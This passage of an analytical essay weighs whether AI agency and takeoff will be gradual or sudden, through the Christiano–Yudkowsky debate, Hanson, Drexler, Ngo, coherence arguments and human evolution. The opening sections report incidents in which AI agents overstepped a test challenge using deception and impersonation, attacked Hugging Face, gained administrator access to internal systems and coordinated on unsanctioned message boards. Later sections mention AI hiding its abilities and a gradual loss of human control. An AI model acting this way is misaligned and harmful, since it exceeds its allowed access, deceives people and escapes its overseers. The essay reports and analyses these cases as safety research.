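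AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also misconfigured some instructions, which led agents to think they could solve the challenge only by going beyond it. This error doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. None tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

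### A general planner or persistence at a task

In both incidents the agents had narrow aims. AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete the challenge it had been set, and METR found that the agents at Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score. Narrow aims don't rule out a general planner, because a general planner can have any aim. The Mythos 5 agent combined programming, research on individuals and deception to pursue one result. This is some evidence that a single process can draw on several skills, and the best support for integration in either incident.

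There is also a good case that these agents were following learned habits. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR also found that agents joined whichever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help them. One agent with a large allowance left ended its run early to gather information for the others, after they pressed it to. This looks more like a trained habit of cooperating than a search for the action with the best outcome. AISI's agent is harder to explain this way, but as with o1's search for the hidden file, learned hacking heuristics might be enough, since hackers often impersonate people.

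Neither incident came close to showing Carlsmith's full set of abilities. At Hugging Face, agents with limited strategic awareness still did serious damage, which supports his remark that AI can cause a lot of harm without seeking power. He also expected such harm to be easier to contain, because such systems don't resist losing power. Hugging Face did shut the agents out, but by then much of the attack had ended because most of the agents had suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

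There was plenty of warning before the attack. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. In late June, some gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." AISI likewise says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. So there was warning when only some of the abilities were present, as people who expect continuous progress would predict, but it did not prevent either incident.

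Incidents could appear gradually even if the behaviour behind them emerged suddenly during training. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour emerges suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforce it. If a developer has kept earlier versions of a model, investigators could test each one for the separate abilities and see whether the misbehaviour began when the last of these abilities became reliable.

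## Christiano's case for continuous progress

If Paul Christiano is right, those earlier versions of the model would misbehave too, only less effectively. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argues that slightly weaker AI would already transform the world, which Yudkowsky later disputed. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI's effects grow from modest to enormous. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that AI will have large effects before superintelligence arrives. In a fast takeoff, the large effects come all at once at the end.

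Christiano isn't certain of this. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Why a cruder version should come first

Christiano's argument is partly economic. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, $5 billion would probably have bought a system that could transform many industries. Its owner would have earned huge profits for six months, so someone would have had good reason to build it. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If some AI could make itself superintelligent in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and that AI would have become superintelligent first.

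Christiano thinks general ability will also arrive gradually. Developers want useful systems, so if a general way of solving problems is very helpful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. General ability should therefore appear early, while it is still crude. Evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so he doesn't expect AI to repeat the sudden jump from apes to humans. Alexander compares such a jump to a company that designs better products every year but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. That can happen only if people overlook an easy improvement for years, and AI companies search hard for easy improvements.

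Christiano also didn't think GPT-3 was missing a core. He expected systems like it to "gracefully glide up" to human-level intelligence. When Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had caused a jump in the graphs of progress, Christiano said not much of one. He estimated that an older design with ongoing fixes was only about a factor of three behind at predicting text. Yudkowsky replied that a decisive new method might also look unremarkable on the usual tasks and improve much faster on tasks few people were measuring.

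Yudkowsky found it quite plausible that general ability would first appear in a crude form. But he doubted that the crude stage would last for years, because developers would respond to such an exciting result by giving the system perhaps a hundred times more computing power. The system might also have skills, such as writing code, that our ancestors lacked when they began to think deeply. This is a good reply, because demand for useful products explains why a crude general planner would come first, but not why it would stay crude for long.

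Christiano accepts that jumps happen in fields where few people work. Go was such a field until DeepMind arrived with far more money and engineers than anyone before it. During the 2021 conversations, he first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the trend in Go programs. He then checked the ratings and found that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he revised his estimate to roughly ten years ahead of the trend and agreed that this was much more than he had first said.

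Christiano still thought AI as a whole would behave differently, because large industries pick up the easy gains quickly. Yudkowsky objected that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small project at the edge of a large transport industry. A commenter similarly objected that startups often beat big companies in crowded markets, so the prediction depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of a field. Language models are now as crowded a field as any, but a small group could still be working on something that gets little of the funding.

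### The output-doubling test

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with less than 3% now, when output doubles about every 25 years. Christiano would be right if each doubling took half as long as the one before, because the doubling times would then be 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8 years. He would be wrong if growth stayed near its present rate until an AI suddenly made output double within a year.

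Yudkowsky expects something like the second outcome, with growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. But he doesn't think output measures what AI can do. World output is the sum of many interdependent industries, so even a large improvement in one barely changes the total. Regulation also delays the benefits. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if the vaccine waits a year for approval. And, as Alexander explains, growth would lag behind the underlying progress if an AI hid its abilities.

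Christiano answered that he expected the early growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips, and thought it unlikely that every country would block all of them. He said he wasn't relying on housing or medicine.

Passing the test wouldn't refute Yudkowsky either. He imagined a group using an advanced chatbot to persuade voters to accept open borders and more housebuilding, which might double output over four years even if the AI had no general core. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the world will get an economic warning, but poor evidence about whether skills merge suddenly inside an AI.

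Alexander gives an example of how steady progress can look sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. If that is all Yudkowsky means, Christiano can agree with him about the underlying progress and disagree only about how much the earlier stages would matter.

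### When AI overtakes its developers

The two disagree more directly about AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that if AI could make progress by itself much faster than people could, it would already have taken over the work when it was only about as fast as they were.

Suppose human researchers improve AI at a speed of 1, and AI working alone manages 0.25 this year, 0.5 next year, 1 the year after and 2 the year after that. If the two speeds add up, the total goes from 1.25 to 1.5, 2 and 3. AI does most of the work by the final year, but the total rises without a sudden jump. In Christiano's own sketch, AI output took a year to double while people led the work, then six months, then three. He thought people and AI working together would probably do better than either alone, which would smooth the change further.

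Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who joined the conversation, suggested thinking about how long each AI system would take to reach superintelligence without help. For a weak enough system, the answer is never. Yudkowsky expects the answer to go from never to quite soon. Christiano expects it to go from never to an extremely long time, and then to shrink steadily, perhaps by half each year. He agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

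Christiano's argument that a fast self-improving AI would have had a slow predecessor assumes that the predecessor could keep improving. If its improvements died out, as a chain reaction does below the critical point, nobody would have seen a slow takeover.

Much the same is true of a threshold in agency. Developers would presumably start relying on a general planner once it worked about as well as the separate skills it replaced, so the switch would hardly change the results. This argument is strong if a weak planner can do part of the work, but it may not hold if planning is useless until it can draw on nearly every skill at once.

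### Smooth equations and sudden changes

A commenter on the published transcript complained that the two men were talking past each other, since continuous models often contain abrupt changes. If someone heats water steadily, its temperature rises until it boils, and then the heat turns water into steam instead. The commenter sketched a simple model in which people improve AI at a constant speed and AI also contributes in proportion to its own quality. With *A* for the quality of AI, *h* for the human contribution and *r* for the strength of the feedback, the model is

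d*A*/d*t* = *h* + *rA*

At first *A* grows almost in a straight line, because people do nearly all the work. Later it grows exponentially. That is a change in kind, but it isn't a jump. Starting from *A* = 0, the speed of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *he*^(*rt*)

so it doubles at equal intervals throughout. When AI's contribution catches up with the human one, total progress is exactly twice as fast as people managed alone. Christiano pointed out that his claim about takeovers is true in this model.

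Christiano did not object to abrupt changes in principle. His own models usually contain one, from exponential to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He also granted that, under some model, AI might go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. He wanted Yudkowsky to provide such a model and explain why AI would make almost no progress on its own and then suddenly a great deal. He found delays caused by people a more plausible source of sudden progress. For example, if companies refused to let AI do research for years and then changed their minds, progress could leap because the unused ability had built up.

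This is a fair demand. The error-recovery model comes closest to meeting it, since researchers can try to measure how fast mistakes multiply and how fast agents fix them. But even in this model, a few irreversible mistakes greatly reduced the jump.

### The five-year forecast

In the comments on the transcript, which was published in November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what he expected from "Stack More Layers" within five years. Christiano thought reasoning (including theorem proving), learning to learn (including new motor skills) and automated research could steadily improve through bigger networks, known training methods and simple ways of using more computing time when the model answers. He didn't expect any of them to reach human level within five years, only "crappy versions of all of them".

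Those five years have just ended, and he was too cautious about mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in 2026. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton suggested in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that AI could plausibly surpass all human mathematicians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

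Part of the forecast may hold even here. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls all AI-generated mathematics so far "conceptually stale", including a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that no human had found despite a $1 million prize. He sees these results as very laborious constructions that combine known pieces in predictable ways, with nothing like AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished Go players. If he is right, AI is better than most people at proving things but still weak at inventing ideas. But a prize-winning construction is much better than a crappy version of theorem proving, even if its ideas are dull.

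The forecast for automated research looks better. METR found that AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic, with human researchers still in control, which is roughly what one would expect from a useful but incomplete automated researcher. Christiano also considered an AI that could propose and test improvements to itself and would eventually become superintelligent, but very slowly. He compared it to a dumb but unusually conscientious child. He put the chance of such an AI within five years at perhaps 10%, and much higher if people made a serious effort. METR's finding doesn't settle this forecast, because it concerns people and AI working together. The forecast about learning to learn is also hard to grade, because he never defined a crude version.

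Christiano deserves some credit for the methods he named. Reinforcement learning was well known in 2021, and letting a model reason for longer before it answers is a simple way to use extra computing time. Someone could object that making these methods work at scale took a lot of cleverness, which he had excluded.

Christiano's correct predictions are only weak evidence against a threshold. Yudkowsky had said he would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed with AI a big deal but no general core, because developers could make a lot of progress wherever they had enormous datasets or could train a system against itself. Christiano's errors were about speed, and they don't show that there is a threshold, because AI can reach a given level sooner than expected without a jump.

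### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time looking for something to bet on before settling on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

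Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google's had official certification. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and giving no solution to the sixth, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The OpenAI researcher who announced the result recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on an easier mathematics test by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic. Google's system also failed on the sixth problem, so the 2025 contest did not contradict Christiano's 4% forecast.

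Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called that one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, which are nearly the same forecast. Christiano later added that neither had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

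Christiano had also written beforehand that a clear win for AI might raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. He said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He added that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

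Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is poor evidence of a threshold in AI ability, because the medal itself depends on a cutoff score. Gold in 2025 required 35 points, so an AI that solved four problems instead of five would have earned silver, a standard an AI had already reached in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. On that account, the gold medal involved some luck and didn't show a jump in ability.

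The bet was also about mathematics, where Yudkowsky had conceded that a program might become very strong without pursuing goals in the wider world. Because both men bet on a date, either steady but rapid improvement or a sudden merging of skills would have won Yudkowsky the bet. To test for a threshold, they would have needed to bet on the size of the largest gain between successive models, across tasks that nobody had trained the models to do.

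## The case that agency is built up from separate skills

Christiano expects a crude general planner to come first and then improve. On the piecemeal view, a general planner may never appear, because what looks like a single ability is several abilities that different systems can supply.

Behaviour can look goal-directed even when the parts that produce it come from different places. A taxi taking a woman to a meeting is an example. Her employer chose the destination, software on the driver's phone picks the route using traffic reports from thousands of other phones, and the driver steers. Someone watching from a helicopter would see the taxi head steadily for the office and go around every closed road. The choice of destination, the traffic reports, the route planning and the driving could each improve without the others, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the taxi's agency to grow,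 whether smoothly or in a jump.

### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson defended an early form of this view in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so effectively that it plans to keep them secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart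 much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In *Meta is max*, a post from earlier that year, he made the same point about innovation generally and added that even computers needed scores of supporting inventions.

Robin Hanson thought that a mind's content, meaning the many things it knows and the many routines it has learned, matters much more than its overall architecture. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a new city with better roads and a better subway, but few people would move there, because most of what makes New York valuable is what it already contains. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a single machine with inputs and outputs, and that one team can get far ahead in a single technology.

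These analogies mostly restate the disagreement, which is about how much one change can add. Suppose ability consists of 10,000 independent pieces of equal value. Doubling the value of one piece then adds 0.01% to the total. If every task instead relies on one shared procedure, doubling the quality of that procedure might double ability at every task. Hanson accepted the general principle. He listed "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, but he didn't think minds were lumpy.

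### What GPT-3 did to Hanson's forecast

Hanson admired Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He expected AI that could use Cyc's database to be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. But GPT-3 learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc. Training it to predict the next token gave it some ability to translate, do sums and write code, although nobody had built those skills into it separately. In 2008 Hanson had dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. GPT-3 was far from human level, but it had a much wider range of skills than someone who agreed with him would have expected.

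*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the forecasts both men made in the debate, also counts Cyc against Hanson. It credits Hanson for expecting AI designs to converge, which would make improvements easy to share, and for stressing computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Readers of the essay disagreed about what deep learning means for Hanson's wider position. One thought his position implied that deep learning couldn't work, since he expected each skill to need its own engineering. Another thought he was right about content, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

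Both readers have a reasonable case because Hanson made two claims. He thought people would have to build the pieces of a mind more or less one at a time, and that a capable mind would consist mostly of such pieces. GPT-3 is strong evidence against the first claim but hardly affects the second, since one training process can produce many unrelated heuristics, just as evolution produced both eyes and kidneys. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 as a huge store of shallow patterns, which is quite close to Hanson's view of what makes up a mind.

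### General ability without a general system

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, goes further and describes general AI without a single mind. Drexler expects general capability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a chip design. One of these tasks is developing new services, so when a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the collection produces one that can. The collection is then general even if none of its members is, and it can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Planning could also be a bounded task, with one service proposing several plans and a person choosing between them.

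GPT-3 is less of a problem for Drexler than for Hanson, because Drexler's view doesn't require each service to have narrow knowledge. A model with very broad knowledge can still do a bounded job and then stop. His view fits less well with jobs that have no natural end, like running a company, where the customer wants someone to notice what needs doing.

A collection of services doesn't rule out every kind of threshold either. Drexler's picture has no missing core, but if the conjunction explanation is right, adding the last missing service could make a large difference.

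### Ngo's six components

Richard Ngo divides agency itself into parts. He discusses the list in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research whose host, Daniel Filan, compares the parts to sliders. Each can be high or low:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained only on physics data might know a great deal without representing itself at all.
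2. Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only the order in which to tackle subproblems.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People often don't, for example when they keep a promise simply because they made it.
4. Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
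5. Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, unlike a smoker who keeps resolving to quit.
6. Flexibility: it changes its plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. Navigation software sends drivers around congestion, so it has a little consequentialism, but it has very little of the rest.

Six separate scores don't give a single ranking from less agentic to more. Suppose one system scores nine out of ten for planning and two for flexibility, and another scores two and nine. Which is more agentic depends on how much weight each score gets. Anyone who predicts a threshold at some "level" of agency therefore has to say which combination of scores they mean. They can do that, much as Carlsmith did for dangerous systems, and they can also argue that high scores occur together.

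Ngo partly agrees with them. An AI that obeys instructions still has to work out intermediate steps towards whatever people ask of it. He accepts that as this ability grows, it becomes increasingly unnatural for the AI to make an exception for humans and never treat them as means to an end. But he suspects that in systems only somewhat better than people, the parts are more loosely connected than Yudkowsky thinks.

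He hopes that AI will become better than humans at useful research before it becomes better at seeking power. Evolution made humans good at expanding into new places, gathering resources and fighting, but put little selection pressure on mathematical ability, so it may be easier for AI to overtake them in research. AI's rapid progress in mathematics fits this hope better than its progress in hacking, which is more like fighting.

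### Goals from one place, plans from another

*Decomposing Agency* divides agency differently, into four parts that separate systems could supply: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and planning. People have long separated these parts. A company has a legal purpose but can't think, so its directors supply the awareness and the planning. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which belongs to someone who has died. In scaffolded AI agents, the goal is often a written instruction, and one model can do the planning while another does the work.

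The essay doesn't claim that such systems will be easy to build or better than unified ones. It notes that planning for a goal doesn't in principle require sharing it, since people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. But it adds that training a very strong general planner without giving it some aims of its own may be hard in practice, and those aims could distort its plans.

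Some of the skills that make up agency are also hard to separate. A doctor who isn't sure of a diagnosis orders a test to learn more, then uses the result to revise her plan. A planner that had to rely on whatever information another system happened to send would be much worse at this.

### The coherence arguments

Some theorists think that the pressure on an agent to be consistent will tend to turn it into something like a unified pursuer of goals. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay ten cents to exchange a drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea, pays to swap it for cocoa, pays again for coffee and pays again for tea. It now has the drink it started with and 30 cents less, and a trader could repeat the trick until the agent's money ran out. No set of values *u* describes these preferences, because it would need

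*u*(tea) > *u*(coffee) > *u*(cocoa) > *u*(tea)

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms of consistency chooses as if it were maximising expected utility,

Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ. Coherence arguments add that an agent which breaks the axioms is liable to lose things it values. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* concludes that strong enough optimisation should remove every such loss that a human could easily spot, so a highly capable agent would look consistent to us. Many people have gone on to infer that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

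Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected that last step in his post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

To see why the first premise is true, let *h* be a complete history of everything that happens, and define

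*u*(*h*) = 1 if the agent acts throughout *h* exactly as it in fact would, and 0 otherwise

Every agent maximises this function, including one that only twitches on the ground. Even the agent with the drinks does, if it wanted all along to hold tea, cocoa, coffee and tea in that order and pay 30 cents. People do have preferences about sequences. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them. The theorem rules out behaviour only after someone has decided what counts as an outcome, and it doesn't specify how to decide that.

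Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence can make some behaviour more likely, while accepting that it makes none impossible. A conflict between an agent's actual preferences remains even though an observer can always invent a preference that would make the agent's behaviour look coherent.

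Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. Perhaps it does this because it likes talking to the gym's sales software. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant and its makers then both have a reason to change how it behaves, and a more consistent competitor has an advantage over it.

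Grace also thinks that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. The agent will probably still want roughly what it wanted before. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting some exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also stop undoing its own work, and so push the world more forcefully in one direction.

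She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) limits the claim further, to systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness.

Grace seems right that a pressure remains, but it isn't much of a threat to the piecemeal view. Suppose a company uses one AI service for purchasing and another for scheduling. The first will pay up to $50 to get a delivery an hour sooner, while the second will accept an hour's delay to save $20. If purchasing pays $40 to gain an hour and scheduling gives an hour back for $20, the company has lost $20 and the delivery arrives no sooner. The company can fix this by setting both services to value an hour at $30. The services are then consistent with each other but still separate, and the goal they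 serve still belongs to the company.

The example has no threshold either. The possible loss on each pair of trades is at most the gap between the two prices, so it shrinks steadily as the prices converge. There is therefore less pressure to remove the last small inconsistency than the first large one. Whether more capable models do become more consistent has to be measured.

### Why unified agents may win

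Agency assembled from parts might be possible but still lose in the market to systems trained as a whole. Ngo said on AXRP that he expects this mainly because developers can train a whole system with one signal of success, which adjusts all its parts at once and shapes them to work together. Parts built separately by different people have to pass information to one another, and something usually gets lost. If each handoff loses 5% of what matters about a project, about 60% is left after ten handoffs (0.95¹⁰).

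Ngo also expects customers to create economic pressure towards more agentic systems, at least until controlling them becomes a serious problem. The broader the job, the more useful it is for an AI to find methods that nobody thought to train it in. Someone who wants a business to grow would rather ask for that once than split the work into services, choose a supplier for each and check that the results fit together.

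Separate parts have advantages too. A company can replace one without retraining the others, inspect each on its own, and use a cheap specialist for a routine job. Passing work between parts has also become easier, partly because of the convergence Hanson predicted. In 2008 two AI systems might have had no common format for stating a fact, but today nearly all the leading systems read and write ordinary text. Text is still a poor way to pass on everything a model has worked out, so developers will probably train parts together where the information is hard to write down and keep them separate where a job is easy to specify and check.

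However, AI agents that divide up work do not always have different abilities. A trained model is easy to copy, so the simplest way to assemble a team is to run the same model many times. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, but nearly all the activity came from copies of one model. Ten copies of a generalist with different assignments may look like Drexler's services, but each copy has the same skills.

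A loose collection is not necessarily safe either. Ngo points out that humanity took over the world without anyone planning it, as many people each extended their influence a little by inventing a better tool or exploring slightly further. If AI systems did the same, people could lose control even if no unified agent tried to take it.

### Agents built one feature at a time

Language-model agents seem to support the piecemeal view, because their abilities were added one at a time and nobody could point to a single release that turned a chatbot into an agent. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only hold a conversation. OpenAI let it browse the web and run code in 2023, and began testing memory across conversations in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic let its coding agent, Claude Code, delegate work to subagents.

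But developers then began training models to use the pieces together. OpenAI trained deep research, a 2025 product that searches the web and writes reports, with reinforcement learning on whole browsing and reasoning tasks. Such training shapes choices like what to search for, which pages to trust and when to stop reading. If training also covers notes and delegation, the model has to learn when to use each tool instead of the others. Choosing between the tools may be a single skill, even though developers introduced them separately.

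Agency may also be a set of habits, such as searching when unsure and writing a note before the context fills up. The agents at Hugging Face may likewise have joined one another's projects out of trained habit. A model can learn all these habits from the same reward and still have no general method for choosing among them.

We can't tell which of these is true from the order in which developers added features. A carpenter may buy a saw one year, a drill the next and a plane the year after, but a visitor can't tell from those purchases whether she can design any piece of furniture or has memorised how to make six.

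The history can even obscure a sudden jump in ability. A model too weak to use a tool gains nothing from having one. If a later model suddenly became good enough at planning to use every tool it had, its developers might well credit the tool they had added last. They could also make the opposite mistake and credit the model for higher scores that came from a better harness.

A more direct test would give an agent an unfamiliar tool, a page of instructions, and a task that requires combining the tool with several familiar ones. An agent that had learned a separate habit for each tool should struggle, while one with a general planner should cope almost immediately. But today's models have trained on so many tools that few new ones are very unfamiliar, so success might show only that the agent had seen something similar before.

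## What human evolution shows about sudden generality

Humans are the only species we know of that can plan in almost any field. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, yet humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. People who expect an agency threshold in AI often argue from this history, roughly as follows:

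1. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, because evolution had time for only a modest number of genetic changes.
2. Natural selection never favoured anyone for building rockets. It favoured people who could chip flint and outwit their rivals.
3. Humans learned to build rockets anyway, along with countless other things their ancestors never did.
4. So a small change to a mind can unlock a great many abilities at once, and the same could happen in AI.

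Soares also uses this history to argue that alignment will fall behind, but the argument about ability stands or falls separately.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives reflection as an example of what the small change might have been. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for both events and practised skills, and he suggests that adding some capacity for reflection might be enough to get a human. That would make human generality a case of the conjunction explanation, with reflection as the last piece.

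### How much the brain changed

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's and uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The best evidence on brain design comes from counting neurons, which the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have done for many species. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews their results and describes the human brain, in terms of neuron numbers, as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Its total number of neurons is remarkable, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. But *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that its mass is normal for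 a primate with that many neurons, as is the share of them in the cerebral cortex, which is larger in some other primates.

A larger number of neurons might not require much new design. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one small protein segment contributed heavily to the growth of primate brains, including ours. Repeating an existing piece of DNA is a fairly simple change. But the proposal is still a hypothesis, and the number of neurons doesn't determine how they are connected. Scientific American also notes that the parts of the brain involved in language and cognition have grown greatly.

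Yudkowsky doesn't think brain size explains much of the difference between humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours. Organs can evolve to be larger quickly when selection favours it, so he would expect evolution to have taken much less time if quadrupling the *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms.

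He also argues that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body, but our ancestors' brains grew.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for AI. If simply tripling the number of neurons produced the jump to human abilities, developers have already had many chances to see a similar jump. OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2, which is more than four triplings. Yudkowsky remarks that many abilities seemed to appear at once in GPT-3, but the two models differed far less than chimpanzees and humans do. A parameter isn't a neuron, so there could still be a critical size that models haven't reached. A missing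 algorithm is a better reason to expect a jump, because making a network larger may not supply it.

The change in design was small, but it took five million years, or about 250,000 generations if each lasts 20 years. There were also species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky calls a slightly worse human. So the history shows that several intermediate minds had far less effect on the world than ours, not that a mind became general in one step.

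### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano argues that the change was sudden because selection hadn't been rewarding the abilities that later mattered. In his 2018 essay, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he says that a chimpanzee's success depends little on its ability to do science or make technology. Passing on knowledge helps the group more than the individual, and selection acts mostly on individuals. Chimpanzees could therefore have remained a few simple changes away from much better culture for a very long time, with little selection pressure for those changes. AI developers reward usefulness all along, so Christiano expects it to grow more steadily in AI.

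Rohin Shah defends this argument in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He imagines studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra to do research on general relativity. The physics would help him learn the algebra quickly. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, because he had spent the earlier years improving gradually at physics instead.

Yudkowsky grants that AI trained to be general should follow a somewhat different curve from our ancestors. But natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it had chosen chimpanzees' genes for their usefulness to chimpanzees. He argues that if a modest number of added genes let humans work in so many fields, there must be ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once", whatever selection was rewarding.

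These claims can both be true, because Yudkowsky's is about which minds are possible and Christiano's is about the route to them. Knowing that a general mind is close to a chimpanzee's doesn't tell us how many useful minds there are on the way to it.

Ngo asks why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills, as Christiano's argument requires. Language, for example, is useless without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. He gives a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills aren't much use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human, and a 15% chance that they are too complex for less capable animals to acquire. In either of the last two cases, progress might be abrupt even under direct selection for the relevant skills. Ngo calls these numbers very rough, and the exercise moved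 him only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff.

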